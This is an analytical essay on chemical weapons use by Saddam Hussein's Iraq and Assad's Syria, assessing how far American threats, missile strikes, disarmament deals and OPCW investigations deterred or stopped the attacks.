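Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. Saddam Hussein expected a short campaign, but the Iranians stopped his army and then pushed it back, and the war lasted eight years. From 1983 Iraq used mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs, and from 1984 it also used nerve agents. Both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war.

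CIA figures published in 2002 range from fewer than 100 dead and injured in an August 1983 attack to between 8,000 and 10,000 at Faw in February 1986. Most people injured by mustard gas survive, so far fewer died, but there is no reliable total. Some of the victims were civilians. In June 1987 Iraqi aircraft dropped mustard gas on the Iranian town of Sardasht and killed roughly a hundred people.

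The best source on Saddam's reasons is the 2004 report of the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion and questioned its former leaders. It is often called the Duelfer report, after the team's leader, Charles Duelfer. Saddam believed after the war with Iran that he had needed gas to defeat larger Iranian forces, especially massed infantry. His vice-president, Taha Yasin Ramadan, also thought that gas had saved Iraq in the ground fighting. They may have overrated it, since Saddam gave his missile attacks on Tehran much of the credit for the ceasefire. But their belief in gas gave Saddam a strong reason to use it again, so his restraint in 1991 needs explaining.

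Iraqi leaders claimed that Iran had used gas first. Tariq Aziz, the foreign minister, admitted Iraq's chemical warfare in 1988 but said "we were victims many times", according to an article from the Wilson Center, an American research institute. In April 1990 Saddam told visiting members of the US Congress that Iraq had considered making the weapons only after an Iranian attack, which it had kept fairly quiet to avoid panicking its troops. This account is convenient for Iraq, because outsiders can hardly check an attack that Iraq says it played down. UN specialists later found Iraqi soldiers with mustard gas injuries but could not establish whose gas it was. In 1998 Iran admitted that it had developed chemical weapons late in the war, though it denied using them. Even if that denial is false, Iran had nothing to match Iraq's arsenal when the Iraqi attacks began.

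### Halabja and the Anfal campaign

In mid-March 1988 Kurdish guerrillas and Iranian troops captured Halabja, a Kurdish town in north-eastern Iraq. On 16 March Iraqi aircraft bombed it with mustard gas and nerve agents. The Arms Control Association's *Report Confirms Iraq Used Sarin in 1991* puts the dead at about 5,000, with another 10,000 people blinded, maimed or disfigured. Lower estimates start at about 3,200, the number of victims whose names researchers had collected. Even the lowest estimate amounts to mass killing, so the claim that states never use these weapons for that purpose is false.

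The attack came during the Anfal, a campaign from February to September 1988 in which Saddam's cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid set out to empty the Kurdish countryside. Human Rights Watch, which interviewed survivors in the early 1990s, estimated that Iraqi forces killed between 50,000 and 100,000 people, while Kurdish officials have put the number at 182,000. Gas killed a minority of the victims. Iraqi forces used it on dozens of villages, partly to drive people out, and then rounded up the villagers and shot them in remote places. A government that controls the territory can kill on this scale with rifles, so most of the Anfal's victims would probably have died even if Iraq had had no gas.

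The Kurds had no gas, almost no protective equipment and, apart from Iran, no ally willing to fight for them. Iraq carried out some of its chemical attacks on their villages in late August 1988, after the ceasefire with Iran. By then the Kurdish guerrillas had no prospect of overthrowing Saddam, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that rulers use gas when their survival is at stake.

### How other governments responded in the 1980s

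In March 1984 the UN Secretary-General sent four specialists to Iran, who found evidence of mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun. UN specialists investigated again in each of the next four years, and their 1986 report named Iraq as the user. Attribution was therefore not the main obstacle to punishing Iraq for its later attacks on Iranian troops.

The Security Council's texts were much milder than the findings:

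- In March 1984 the Council condemned the use of chemical weapons but did not say who had used them.
- In March 1986 it named Iraq, in a statement by its president, but imposed no penalty.
- In May 1988, two months after Halabja, Resolution 612 condemned chemical attacks in the war and told both sides to refrain from them.
- In August 1988 Resolution 620 promised to consider "appropriate and effective measures" if anyone used chemical weapons again. Iraq was attacking Kurdish villages with gas that same week. When the UN offered to send experts to investigate, Iraq refused, as did Turkey, where many of the survivors had fled.

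The United States knew early that Iraq was using chemical weapons. On 1 November 1983 Jonathan Howe, a State Department official, told Secretary of State George Shultz that Iraq was using them almost daily. Battle's *Shaking Hands with Saddam Hussein* (2003) collects declassified American documents on how Washington moved closer to Iraq between 1980 and 1984. The accompanying National Security Archive press release, *U.S. Documents Show Embrace of Saddam Hussein in Early 1980s* (2003), attributes American support to fear that Iraq would collapse and to Washington's wish to secure oil, project power and protect its allies.

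The press release also criticises Donald Rumsfeld, President Reagan's special envoy, for not raising chemical weapons with Saddam when they met in December 1983. Rumsfeld did mention them to Aziz. In March 1984 the American government publicly condemned Iraq's use of gas, and Rumsfeld returned to Baghdad that month partly to repair the damage to relations. A cable sent to prepare him for the visit said that the condemnation did not signal a change of policy and that the American wish for better relations was "undiminished". The two countries restored full diplomatic relations in November. The National Security Archive's *The Saddam Hussein Sourcebook* describes how government and private business pursued closer ties despite widespread proof of the chemical attacks.

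In September 1988 the US Senate voted for economic sanctions on Iraq for gassing the Kurds. The Reagan administration opposed the bill, and it never became law. The following January, 149 governments met in Paris and condemned chemical weapons without naming Iraq. The Iraqi attacks, and later the Gulf War, gave new urgency to the talks that produced the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Saddam therefore had good reason in the 1980s to think he would face few consequences for using gas. Nobody with the power to punish Iraq seriously threatened to, so this period is poor evidence that deterrence by punishment fails. It is better evidence of how governments treat a violator who is useful to them.

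### Iraq's germ weapons

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it already had chemical weapons and was hurrying to add biological ones. Its biological programme had begun in the 1970s and faltered, and Iraq revived it in 1985, during the war with Iran. Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, after losing the Gulf War, so it was not a full party while it built its biological weapons.

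In April 1990 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and head of military industry, ordered the scientists to produce usable weapons as quickly as possible. *Iraq Says It Was Poised To Use Biological, Chemical Weapons* (Smith, Washington Post, August 1995) reports that Iraqi officials admitted to the UN filling about 200 missile warheads and bombs with three biological agents in December 1990 and sending them to air bases and other sites. Iraq used none of them. It secretly destroyed large numbers of undeclared weapons in July 1991 and hid the full extent of the programme from UN inspectors until 1995.

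Iraq, like the Soviet Union, had kept its biological weapons secret, so they could not deter anyone. Saddam was more open about his chemical weapons. The chemical volume of the survey group's report (Special Advisor to the DCI, 2004) opens with an April 1990 speech in which he said that Iraq did not need an atomic bomb because it had "the dual chemical", a new type of chemical munition.

### The American warning in Geneva

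On 9 January 1991, a week before the war began, US Secretary of State James Baker met Aziz in Geneva with a letter from President George H. W. Bush to Saddam. In *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* (2000), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, reconstructs what the Americans said and meant, largely from their memoirs.

In the letter Bush said that the United States would not tolerate chemical or biological attacks or the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, and would hold Saddam responsible for terrorism against the coalition. If Saddam ordered such acts, he and his country would "pay a terrible price". Baker was more specific in person, saying that if Iraq used any chemical or biological weapons in the war, the United States would no longer aim only to free Kuwait but would also seek "the elimination of the current Iraqi regime". He did not mention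 nuclear weapons, but he later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that the United States might use them.

The nuclear part of the threat was a bluff. At Camp David on 24 December, Bush had ruled out nuclear retaliation even for a chemical or biological attack, and his advisers saw no reason to let Iraq know. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition's forces, had secretly proposed an explicit nuclear threat. Walter Boomer, the Marine commander, told a reporter that the answer to a gas attack would be "something worse, something terrible", and later admitted that he had made this up.

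### Whether the warning worked

Several Iraqis later said the warning had worked. General Wafic al-Samarrai, the head of military intelligence, recalled telling Saddam that the Americans would answer gas with nuclear weapons, and called the warning "quite severe and quite effective". In 1995 Iraqi officials gave UN inspectors the same explanation for not using their germ weapons.

Sagan gives three reasons to distrust this testimony. First, Iraq wanted sympathy in the 1990s, and it helped to appear as the victim of nuclear threats. Second, telling his officers that he had spared Iraq a nuclear holocaust was more dignified for Saddam than admitting that he had feared for his own position. Third, Iraq set fire to the oil fields and ordered terrorist attacks on American targets, which were two of the three things Bush had said he would not tolerate. In 2000 Sagan concluded that nobody knew what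 effect, if any, the nuclear threats had had.

Researchers had much better evidence after American troops captured Saddam and his archives in 2003, including recordings of his meetings. The Wilson Center's *New NPIHP Documents Show Iraqi Responses to US Deterrence Signaling* announced the release of 26 translated documents. In Foreign Policy's *New information reveals why Saddam Hussein never used chemical weapons* (2013), Benjamin Buch and Sagan draw on the recordings and on Saddam's interrogation. They are more sceptical of the American threats than Sagan was in 2000.

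One argument is that the American warning against using chemical weapons may not have reached Saddam. Aziz refused to deliver Bush's letter, and Saddam told his interrogators he had not known that Baker's threats concerned chemical weapons. But the National Interest's *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War* quotes Baker as saying in 2010 that Saddam, asked why he had not used gas, "recalled the substance" of the Geneva warning. Saddam's denial is also hard to believe because Sagan noted in 2000 that the Iraqi minutes of the Geneva meeting closely match Baker's account of what he said, and it would have been odd for Saddam never to learn what was in his own government's record of the last talks before a war.

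The recording Buch and Sagan rely on most comes from mid-January 1991, days after the Geneva meeting. Saddam told his air force commander and Kamel to make sure that the people who would fire the chemical and germ warheads had them. He named as targets the Saudi cities of Riyadh and Jeddah and "all the Israeli cities, all of them". Buch and Sagan read this as evidence that Baker's warning had made little impression. But when asked when he would use the weapons, Saddam said he would do so only if he was "obliged" and there was "great necessity". A ruler who had decided not to strike first, but wanted to be able to strike back, would give much the same orders.

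### A weapon for the last resort

Buch and Sagan argue that Saddam held the weapons back to deter an American or Israeli attack with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to keep the coalition from marching on Baghdad. He told his interrogators that the weapons were for defending Iraq's sovereignty, which the war over Kuwait had not threatened, and that people would have called him stupid if he had used them for anything less.

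Saddam said it would have been stupid to use gas in Kuwait, but he did not say why. The obvious reason is that it would have given the Americans cause to do something much worse to him, so his explanation overlaps with deterrence. He also told his military advisers that if the war went badly, the Americans, the British or the Israelis would use nuclear weapons on him and he would have to reply with what he had. This shows that he feared escalation, whether or not Baker's words in Geneva added to the fear.

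A threat deters an enemy only if he expects acting to leave him worse off than not acting. Suppose, for illustration, that Saddam saw a 20 per cent chance of an American nuclear strike if he used gas and a 15 per cent chance if he did not. Only the extra five points would count against using it. David Palkki, then deputy director of the archive that holds the captured records, made essentially this argument in 2010 at The Washington Institute, an American think tank. Saddam thought that the United States might use nuclear weapons over Kuwait whatever he did, and had rehearsed evacuating parts of Baghdad. He also believed that Washington had wanted to overthrow him since the late 1970s, so Baker was threatening something that Saddam already expected the Americans to attempt.

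Palkki is probably right about the nuclear threat, but his argument about regime change is weaker. Saddam could believe that the Americans wanted to remove him and still doubt that they would accept the casualties. The Iraq specialist Amatzia Baram told the same meeting that Saddam had expected American aversion to casualties to lead to an early withdrawal. If so, gassing thousands of American soldiers was one of the few things that might have persuaded the United States to march on Baghdad. The oil fires also fit this reading, because Baker had explicitly threatened to remove the regime if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, while the prohibitions Saddam broke carried a vaguer penalty.

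It is harder to tell whether fear of retaliation stopped Iraq from using gas against Israel. Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, tests a range of explanations against the captured records and concludes that American and Israeli deterrence played only a minimal role. However, Saddam fired conventional missiles at Israeli cities for weeks, hoping to draw Israel into the war and split the Arab states from the coalition. Gas would have been even more likely to provoke Israel, so his use of only conventional explosives suggests that he wanted Israel to attack, but only in a way he could survive.

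### Explanations that do not depend on threats

Iraq may have been unable to use its chemical weapons. Coalition bombing had cut Iraqi supply lines and communications, and the ground war lasted only about 100 hours. Coalition soldiers, unlike most Iranians, had good masks and suits. The coalition also found no evidence that Iraq had moved chemical munitions into Kuwait, but this is weak evidence of inability, because Saddam would have had no reason to send them if he had already decided not to use them.

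These difficulties may well explain why Iraq used no gas on the battlefield. They do not explain why it put no chemical or biological warheads on the missiles it fired at cities far from the front for more than five weeks before the ground war ended. Palkki points out that Kamel had told Saddam in January that all the chemical and biological weapons were ready, and that the missiles reached Israel and Saudi Arabia. The National Interest argues that the coalition's bombing destroyed Iraq's chemical and biological facilities and so removed Saddam's main reason for using the weapons. But the Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had dispersed the bombs and warheads before the war and that they apparently stayed hidden until July 1991, so Iraq probably had them throughout the fighting.

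Saddam overestimated his chemical weapons, so a belief that gas was of little use against a modern army does not explain why he left them in storage. That belief would have been reasonable, but Foreign Policy reports that he told his advisers the chemical arsenal was "200 times" more powerful than it had been in the war with Iran.

The coalition's limited aims are a better explanation. Bush had promised to free Kuwait, and he stopped once he had. If Saddam was keeping the weapons to use against a coalition march on Baghdad, he never faced one. The American threat may therefore have worked partly because Saddam could survive by obeying it. This fits the argument by Knopf and his co-authors that a threat needs an assurance.

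Duelfer found that Iraq's leaders thought their chemical and biological weapons had played a large part in deterring the Americans from going on to Baghdad. Bush and his advisers gave other reasons for stopping, such as the limits of the UN mandate and the burden of occupying Iraq. Whether or not the Iraqi belief was true, it left Saddam more convinced than ever that he needed such weapons. Many Americans saw the war's outcome as a success for deterrence, but it also gave Saddam a reason to want to rebuild his arsenal.

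### The price of an ambiguous threat

Sagan thinks the United States should not repeat its hints of nuclear retaliation, even if they helped in 1991. A threat is credible if the enemy thinks the threatener's interests, forces and reputation make retaliation likely. Most of these factors are fixed before a crisis begins, and an enemy can dismiss a threatening speech as a bluff. But a threat can make it more embarrassing for the president to do nothing. It therefore adds deterrence only by making it harder for him to back down, which Sagan calls the "commitment trap".

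Some invented numbers show how the trap works. Suppose that without a threat, the chance of a chemical attack is 10 per cent, and the chance that a president responds to one with nuclear weapons is 1 per cent. The overall chance of nuclear use is then one in a thousand. Now suppose a threat halves the chance of an attack to 5 per cent but raises the chance of a nuclear response to 20 per cent. The overall chance of nuclear use rises to one in a hundred.

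Sagan's evidence that leaders feel bound by such words comes from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy had warned the Soviet Union, in rather vague terms, against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. When he learned the missiles were there, he felt his warning obliged him to act, and he told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care."

The Gulf War is a partial counterexample, because Bush let others believe he was threatening nuclear retaliation although he had privately decided against it. But Iraq never tested that decision, and nobody knows whether he would have kept to it if thousands of American soldiers had died. A later president could not easily copy him, because the memoirs revealed the bluff. A future threat would have to be more explicit to be believed, and would bind the president more tightly. Sagan recommends promising a swift and devastating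 conventional response instead.

Threatening a dictator is also dangerous because it can loosen his control of the weapons. In the January recording, Saddam said that if his commanders stopped hearing his voice, they would hear somebody else's and could then attack their targets. Buch and Sagan take this as strong evidence that he had delegated authority to use chemical and biological weapons if a strike on Baghdad killed him or cut him off. A bomb that happened to kill him, or just a broken telephone line, might then have started the attack the Americans were trying to prevent.

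### The uprising of March 1991

The coalition stopped fighting on 28 February. Within days, Shia rebels had taken several cities in southern Iraq, and the fall of Karbala badly shook the regime. Former members of the chemical weapons programme told the Iraq Survey Group that on about 7 March Kamel had ordered them to prepare an attack. Helicopters dropped between 10 and 32 bombs containing the nerve agent sarin on rebels around Karbala. Most of the bombs apparently failed, and over the next two weeks Iraqi forces dropped some 200 bombs filled with tear gas. Nobody knows how many people the sarin killed. The Arms Control Association describes the attack as much smaller than the one on Halabja.

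American troops were still inside Iraq at the time of the sarin attack, and the United States had some warning. The Department of Defense cites an American intelligence report of 8 March that Iraq had considered dropping "special ordnance" on the town of Hillah, possibly with Saddam's approval. But outsiders did not confirm the attack until the survey group's 2004 report, after Saddam had lost power for other reasons.

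Taken literally, the Geneva warnings covered this attack. Bush's letter ruled out the use of chemical weapons, and Baker had threatened to remove the regime after "any use of weapons like that". But Baker was speaking about the war over Kuwait, which had since stopped, and he had first mentioned attacks on American forces. An Iraqi official might therefore have doubted that the threat also applied to attacks on Iraqis.

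Fear of American retaliation did not stop Iraq from attacking, but it made the regime hide what it was doing. Kamel's officers had mustard gas but ruled it out because it lingers and is easy to detect, and one participant said they did not want the coalition to find out.

### Comparing the four episodes

| Opponent | Could it retaliate with gas or worse? | Danger to the regime | Iraq's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
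| Iranian army, 1983–88 | Barely, especially at first | Serious at times | Used gas repeatedly |
| Kurdish civilians, 1988 | No | Slight by late August | Used gas, killing thousands |
| Coalition and Israel, January–February 1991 | Yes, including with nuclear weapons | Serious, but the coalition stopped short of Baghdad | Prepared the weapons and did not use them |
| Shia rebels, March 1991 | No | Extreme | Used sarin on a small scale |

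Iraq used gas on opponents who could not retaliate in kind, but not on those who could respond with something worse. Japan followed the same pattern in the Second World War. The level of danger to the regime explains Iraq's choices less well, since it gassed Kurdish villages when the danger was slight and Shia rebels when it was extreme. Moral objections to gas cannot explain the restraint of early 1991, because the same government had used gas at Halabja three years earlier and used it again at Karbala about a week after the ceasefire.

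However, four episodes under one ruler are not enough to separate the effect of threatened retaliation from that of other circumstances. The opponents who could retaliate also had the best masks, so Iraq might have withheld gas on the battlefield because it is of little use against a modern army. The great powers had tolerated Iraq's use of gas during its war with Iran, but in 1991 several of them were fighting Iraq, so Saddam had reason to expect a harsher response even leaving aside nuclear weapons. The coalition also did not try to overthrow him, so he did not have to choose between using the weapons and losing power.

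The most important gap in this evidence is whether a ruler who is about to lose everything can still be deterred. Saddam's statements suggest he would have used chemical and biological weapons if the coalition had advanced on Baghdad in 1991. American troops advanced on Baghdad in 2003, but Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles by then.

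## Whether threats and inspections stopped Syria

In 1991 the United States was trying to prevent Iraq from using gas on American forces. Its first warning to Syria also came before any recorded attack, but the warning failed, and outside governments then had to stop a campaign that had already begun. That is usually harder than preventing one, because the ruler must give up a weapon he finds useful and back down in public. Between 2012 and 2018 outsiders tried warnings, a threat of air strikes, a disarmament deal, investigations and two rounds of missile strikes.

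### The red line and the attack on Ghouta

On 20 August 2012, a year and a half after the Syrian uprising began, President Obama said that the use of chemical weapons would cross a "red line". Schneider and Luetkefend compiled a dataset of chemical attacks in Syria for the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin. The first credibly reported attack in their dataset was in the city of Homs on 23 December 2012. Other small attacks followed. In June 2013 the American government concluded that Bashar al-Assad's forces had used chemical weapons several times on a small scale, and responded by promising military aid to the rebels.

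Obama had not said how large an attack would have to be for him to respond, or what he would do. Whether or not Assad's commanders meant the early attacks as tests, they learned that small attacks did not bring air strikes.

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a belt of rebel-held suburbs around Damascus. Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* cites a recent count by the Syrian Network for Human Rights of at least 1,144 dead, and other research that puts the toll as high as 1,466. The first official estimates, made within days of the attack, were at least 350 deaths from the British government and 1,429 from the American government.

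UN investigators soon confirmed that someone had used sarin "on a relatively large scale", but their mandate did not allow them to say who. Assad's government and Russia blamed the rebels. Schneider and Luetkefend point out that government forces used the same home-made type of rocket several times before and after the attack.

### What the threat of air strikes achieved

Obama prepared to bomb Syria, then asked Congress for approval, which it might well have refused. On 9 September he postponed the strikes to allow time for diplomacy, and five days later the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Syria submitted its accession to the CWC the same day, and was bound by the treaty a month later. The Security Council unanimously backed the plan.

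Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, according to *Assad's chemical legacy*, an analysis by the Polish defence news site Defence24. Ships took the chemicals out of the country, and by August 2014 other countries had destroyed them under OPCW supervision. This was the largest concession outsiders ever got from Assad over chemical weapons, and they got it without missile strikes.

The deal seems to have worked because Assad could give up his chemical weapons and stay in power. Syria had built the arsenal mainly to deter Israel, and the government had aircraft and artillery to use against lightly armed rebels. Jeffrey Knopf and his co-authors argue that a threat needs to come with an assurance, and this threat came with a good one. As long as the inspectors needed Assad's cooperation, governments that wanted him gone had a reason to deal with him.

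But the plan relied on Syria's own account of what it had. Inspectors kept finding gaps in that account and listed 26 issues for Syria to explain. Syria had resolved only seven of them by the time Assad fell. In December 2024 the OPCW (2024) was still warning its members about "significant amounts" of chemical weapons that Syria might never have declared, and about declared weapons whose fate inspectors could not verify.

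### The turn to chlorine

In April 2014, while ships were still removing the chemicals Syria had declared, Syrian helicopters began dropping chlorine on towns in northern Hama province, where rebels were threatening the main road between Damascus and Aleppo. Schneider and Luetkefend count at least 43 chlorine attacks in three months. International investigators later found at least 17 attacks on the small town of Kafr Zita and its surroundings, so many that residents could no longer remember the dates.

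Syria could lawfully keep chlorine for purifying water, so inspectors had no reason to remove it. At the end of April the OPCW announced a mission to find out whether anyone was using chlorine as a weapon. This mission, too, had no authority to name the attacker, and no government responded with force.

Chlorine is far less lethal than sarin, so it is not obvious why an army short of helicopters would use them to drop it. Schneider and Luetkefend attribute 58 chlorine attacks to the government between March and June 2015, when it was losing Idlib province. Only three hit areas the two sides were fighting over. Most hit rebel-held towns behind the front, some far behind it, and the attacks' average distance from the front grew as the government retreated.

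The researchers infer that the purpose was collective punishment. The government had too few soldiers to hold the whole country, so it tried to make life unbearable in areas it didn't control until people fled or turned against the rebels. Gas was a small part of this campaign, but it was frightening because it could reach families in the shelters where they hid from bombs. In early 2018, during the final offensive against Eastern Ghouta, rescue workers counted more than 23,000 projectiles and only 19 chlorine attacks, yet survivors almost unanimously told the researchers that fear of gas was widespread.

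The clearest case is Douma, the last town to hold out in Eastern Ghouta. A chlorine attack killed at least 43 people there on 7 April 2018, and the head of a women's centre called it "the knockout". Local rebels agreed to surrender within hours, according to *The Strategic Terror of Chemical Weapons* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2020).

It is harder to say how much gas added to the effect of everything else. Douma was surrounded, hungry and under constant shelling, and would probably have fallen soon anyway. Rebels may also have preferred to blame gas for their defeats. The researchers cite surveys in which refugees from the worst-hit neighbourhoods were more willing to accept a settlement with Assad, but the surveys measured the effect of violence in general. More than 500,000 Syrians had already fled abroad by December 2012, when the first recorded chemical attack took place.

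If gas added only a little to the campaign, a modest threat should have been enough to make Assad give it up. Schneider and Luetkefend disagree. They think he was bound to challenge the red line because he was fighting for survival and saw no real difference between gas and his other ways of punishing civilians. But a simpler explanation for the attacks of 2014 to 2016 is that nobody punished them.

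### The missile strikes of 2017 and 2018

On 4 April 2017 a Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhoun, a town in Idlib, and killed about 90 people. Three days later the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase the aircraft had taken off from. This was the first deliberate US attack on Assad's forces, and researchers have confirmed no sarin attack in Syria since.

The chlorine attacks continued. On 4 February 2018, for example, a helicopter dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqeb. Assad's commanders could reasonably have concluded that the Americans would punish sarin but tolerate chlorine. They had to revise that conclusion when the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at several government sites a week after the chlorine attack on Douma. The allies had apparently responded to the number of deaths and the pictures of them rather than to the type of gas.

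*The Syrian Chemical Weapons Complex* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2020) compares the attacks with flight records and links many of them to helicopters supporting the Tiger Forces, an elite formation that moved from one offensive to the next. The allied strikes in 2018 did not target this unit. Only 10 to 15 of the air force's 51 transport helicopters of that type still worked by then, so a few missiles could have crippled the campaign, a form of deterrence by denial.

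The researchers believe that such a strike would have done the most good in 2014, and that the later strikes showed that outsiders could contain the risk of a wider war. The second point is less certain than they suggest. Russian aircraft and soldiers had been fighting alongside Assad's forces since 2015, and the Americans warned Moscow before they fired. Russia tolerated two brief strikes but might not have accepted the destruction of Assad's helicopters.

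In February 2019 Schneider and Luetkefend wrote that the strikes had restored deterrence, because there had been no chlorine attack since Douma. That May, government forces fired chlorine at rebel positions near the village of Kbanah. The United States took four months to confirm the attack and did not strike again.

The researchers recorded only one chemical attack in the two years after Douma. This may be partly because Assad was winning and had fewer rebel towns left to besiege. His chemical attacks had always come in waves, during major battles. But between the spring of 2019 and March 2020 his army fought another major offensive, in the north-west, which drove hundreds of thousands of people from their homes. Earlier offensives like it had brought dozens of chlorine attacks, but the only recorded attack in this one was at Kbanah. This is the best evidence that the strikes had some effect,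 although Russia may also have told Assad to stop.

### Counting attacks and counting deaths

Schneider and Luetkefend began with 498 reports of chemical attacks between December 2012 and April 2018 and accepted 336. They gave each accepted report one of three grades:

- "Credibly substantiated" means that one highly reliable source, or two independent secondary sources, supported it.
- "Confirmed" means that two highly reliable sources, or three secondary ones, did.
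- "Comprehensively confirmed" means that three highly reliable sources supported it or a competent international body had confirmed it.

They rejected the other 162 reports because the reports were implausible, an international body had dismissed them, or nobody could find evidence. *The Syrian Regime’s Approach to Chemical Warfare* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2020) raised the total to 349 accepted attacks out of 519 reports.

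The 2019 study attributes about 98 per cent of the attacks to the government and the rest to Islamic State. Much of the evidence comes from doctors, rescue workers and activists in rebel areas, who would have been less likely to hear of a rebel attack on a government district, so the dataset may undercount attacks by other groups. It is unlikely to be wrong about who carried out most of the attacks it includes, because more than half took place in the north-west and around Aleppo, where 92 per cent came from the air, and the rebels had no aircraft.

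The study's most quoted finding is that about 90 per cent of the attacks came after August 2013. The period after the Ghouta attack was also about seven times as long as the one before it, so this figure does not by itself show that the threat and the disarmament deal made matters much worse.

| | Up to and including Ghouta | After Ghouta, to April 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted attacks | About 34 | About 302 |
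| Length of period | 8 months | 55 months |
| Attacks a month | About 4 | Between 5 and 6 |
| Deadliest attack | Ghouta, at least 1,144 dead on recent counts | Khan Shaykhoun, about 90 dead |

The monthly rate therefore rose by only about a quarter, and even that increase may not be real. The researchers write that reporting was haphazard in the first years of the war, so they have probably missed more early attacks than later ones. The average also doesn't show that attacks fell off for several months after the deal.

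Most of the deaths came before the deal, even though most of the attacks came after it. Medical workers and rescuers counted 188 people killed directly by chlorine over the whole war, and more than 5,000 injured. The Ghouta attack, which came before the deal, killed about six times as many people as all the chlorine attacks together.

Judging by the number of attacks, which is the better measure of whether Syria obeyed the ban on chemical weapons, outside pressure failed for years. The number of deaths better shows whether the government was killing on a large scale with gas, and no chemical attack after 2013 killed nearly as many people as the one on Ghouta that year. The attacks also frightened people into leaving their homes, which neither count measures.

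### How investigators named the attacker, and who stopped them

In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously set up a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify who was responsible for attacks. In 2016 it blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks. In February 2017 more than 40 countries supported a resolution to impose sanctions over those attacks, but Russia and China vetoed it.

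That October the mechanism blamed the government for the sarin at Khan Shaykhoun. By surrendering its stockpile under the disarmament deal, Syria had made it easier to trace whatever it kept. The OPCW had analysed the chemicals surrendered in 2014, and part of the mechanism's evidence was that impurities in the Khan Shaykhoun sarin matched them.

Russia objected that the investigators had never visited the town and had relied on samples that others had collected. These were real weaknesses. The investigators replied that the town, which a jihadist group controlled, was too dangerous to visit. Samples supplied by the Syrian government also contained sarin, so the remaining dispute was about how the sarin got there. In November 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the mechanism's mandate, and the mechanism closed.

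The OPCW's members, none of which has a veto, then voted by 82 to 24 at a special session in June 2018 to have the organisation's own staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. By January 2026 the team set up to do this had issued five reports, which named the attacker in seven cases. Together, the team and the joint mechanism have named a culprit in about a dozen of the roughly 350 attacks in the dataset.

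Russia and its allies argued that the OPCW had no right to identify attackers, because only the Security Council could assign blame. The dispute continues. OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) set out the background to the 2018 decision because several delegations had raised the matter again. At the Security Council in June 2026, China complained that some of the OPCW's "accountability mechanisms" had exceeded their mandates, according to Xinhua's *China calls for early resolution of Syrian chemical weapons issue* (2026). The usual reply is that identifying an attacker is a finding of fact, not a punishment, and that it would make little sense for a treaty banning chemical weapons to stop its own inspectors from saying who used them.

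The fiercest dispute was about Douma, where Syria and Russia said rescue workers had staged the attack. In an assessment leaked in 2019, an OPCW engineer judged that the two gas cylinders were more likely placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. The OPCW replied that he was not on the core team and had not seen all the evidence. Its identification team re-examined the case, including the staging theory, and in January 2023 found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. That is a lower standard than a criminal court would use, but nobody has convincingly explained how 43 people died if the attack was staged.

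That finding took almost five years. The United States, Britain and France had relied on their own intelligence and fired their missiles within a week, so the OPCW's work came far too late to guide the strikes. It did guide the OPCW's own penalty, which began with a decision its Executive Council adopted in July 2020 on Syria's "possession and use" of chemical weapons, described in an OPCW (2024) report to the Security Council. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended its right to vote and some other privileges. Losing a vote at the OPCW is unlikely to make a ruler who is fighting for his life give up a weapon.

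### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened the country to the inspectors. In October 2025 the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* mentioned evidence of a nerve agent at a site that Assad's officials had never declared. The OPCW has kept staff in Syria continuously since November 2025.

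In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with equipment and documents. Syria's representative at the OPCW said there were more than 70 bombs and rockets, and that the find also included ingredients for sarin. According to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), some of the rockets were the same type as those used at Ghouta. In June the new government added a production plant, two storage sites and another chemical to Syria's declaration. The OPCW restored Syria's rights in July.

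In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria since 2014. An American diplomat told the Security Council that the munitions due for destruction included types linked to both the Ghouta and Khan Shaykhoun attacks (News, *Syria announces 1st chemical materials destruction since fall of Assad regime*, 2026).

These finds prove that the 2013 declaration was false, and they make the claim that rebels carried out the Ghouta attack even harder to believe. Russia still contests the findings. Its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, told the Council in September that he had "reasonable doubts" and that the sole purpose of the OPCW's work was to pin chemical crimes on the former government, The National reported. Syria's new rulers, some of them former rebels, have an interest in blaming Assad, and they had controlled the country for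 more than a year before the May discovery, but evidence collected long before they took power supports the same conclusions.

At the OPCW's annual conference in November 2026, its new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, reported that her staff had just identified what they believed was more equipment for making or using chemical weapons. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) adds that she and several Syrian ministers had agreed to work faster. In the UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain praised Syria for choosing "to cooperate rather than obstruct" but said that much remained to be done. Syria asked for a joint timetable for finishing the work and ending the OPCW's treatment of it as a special case, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical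 weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*.

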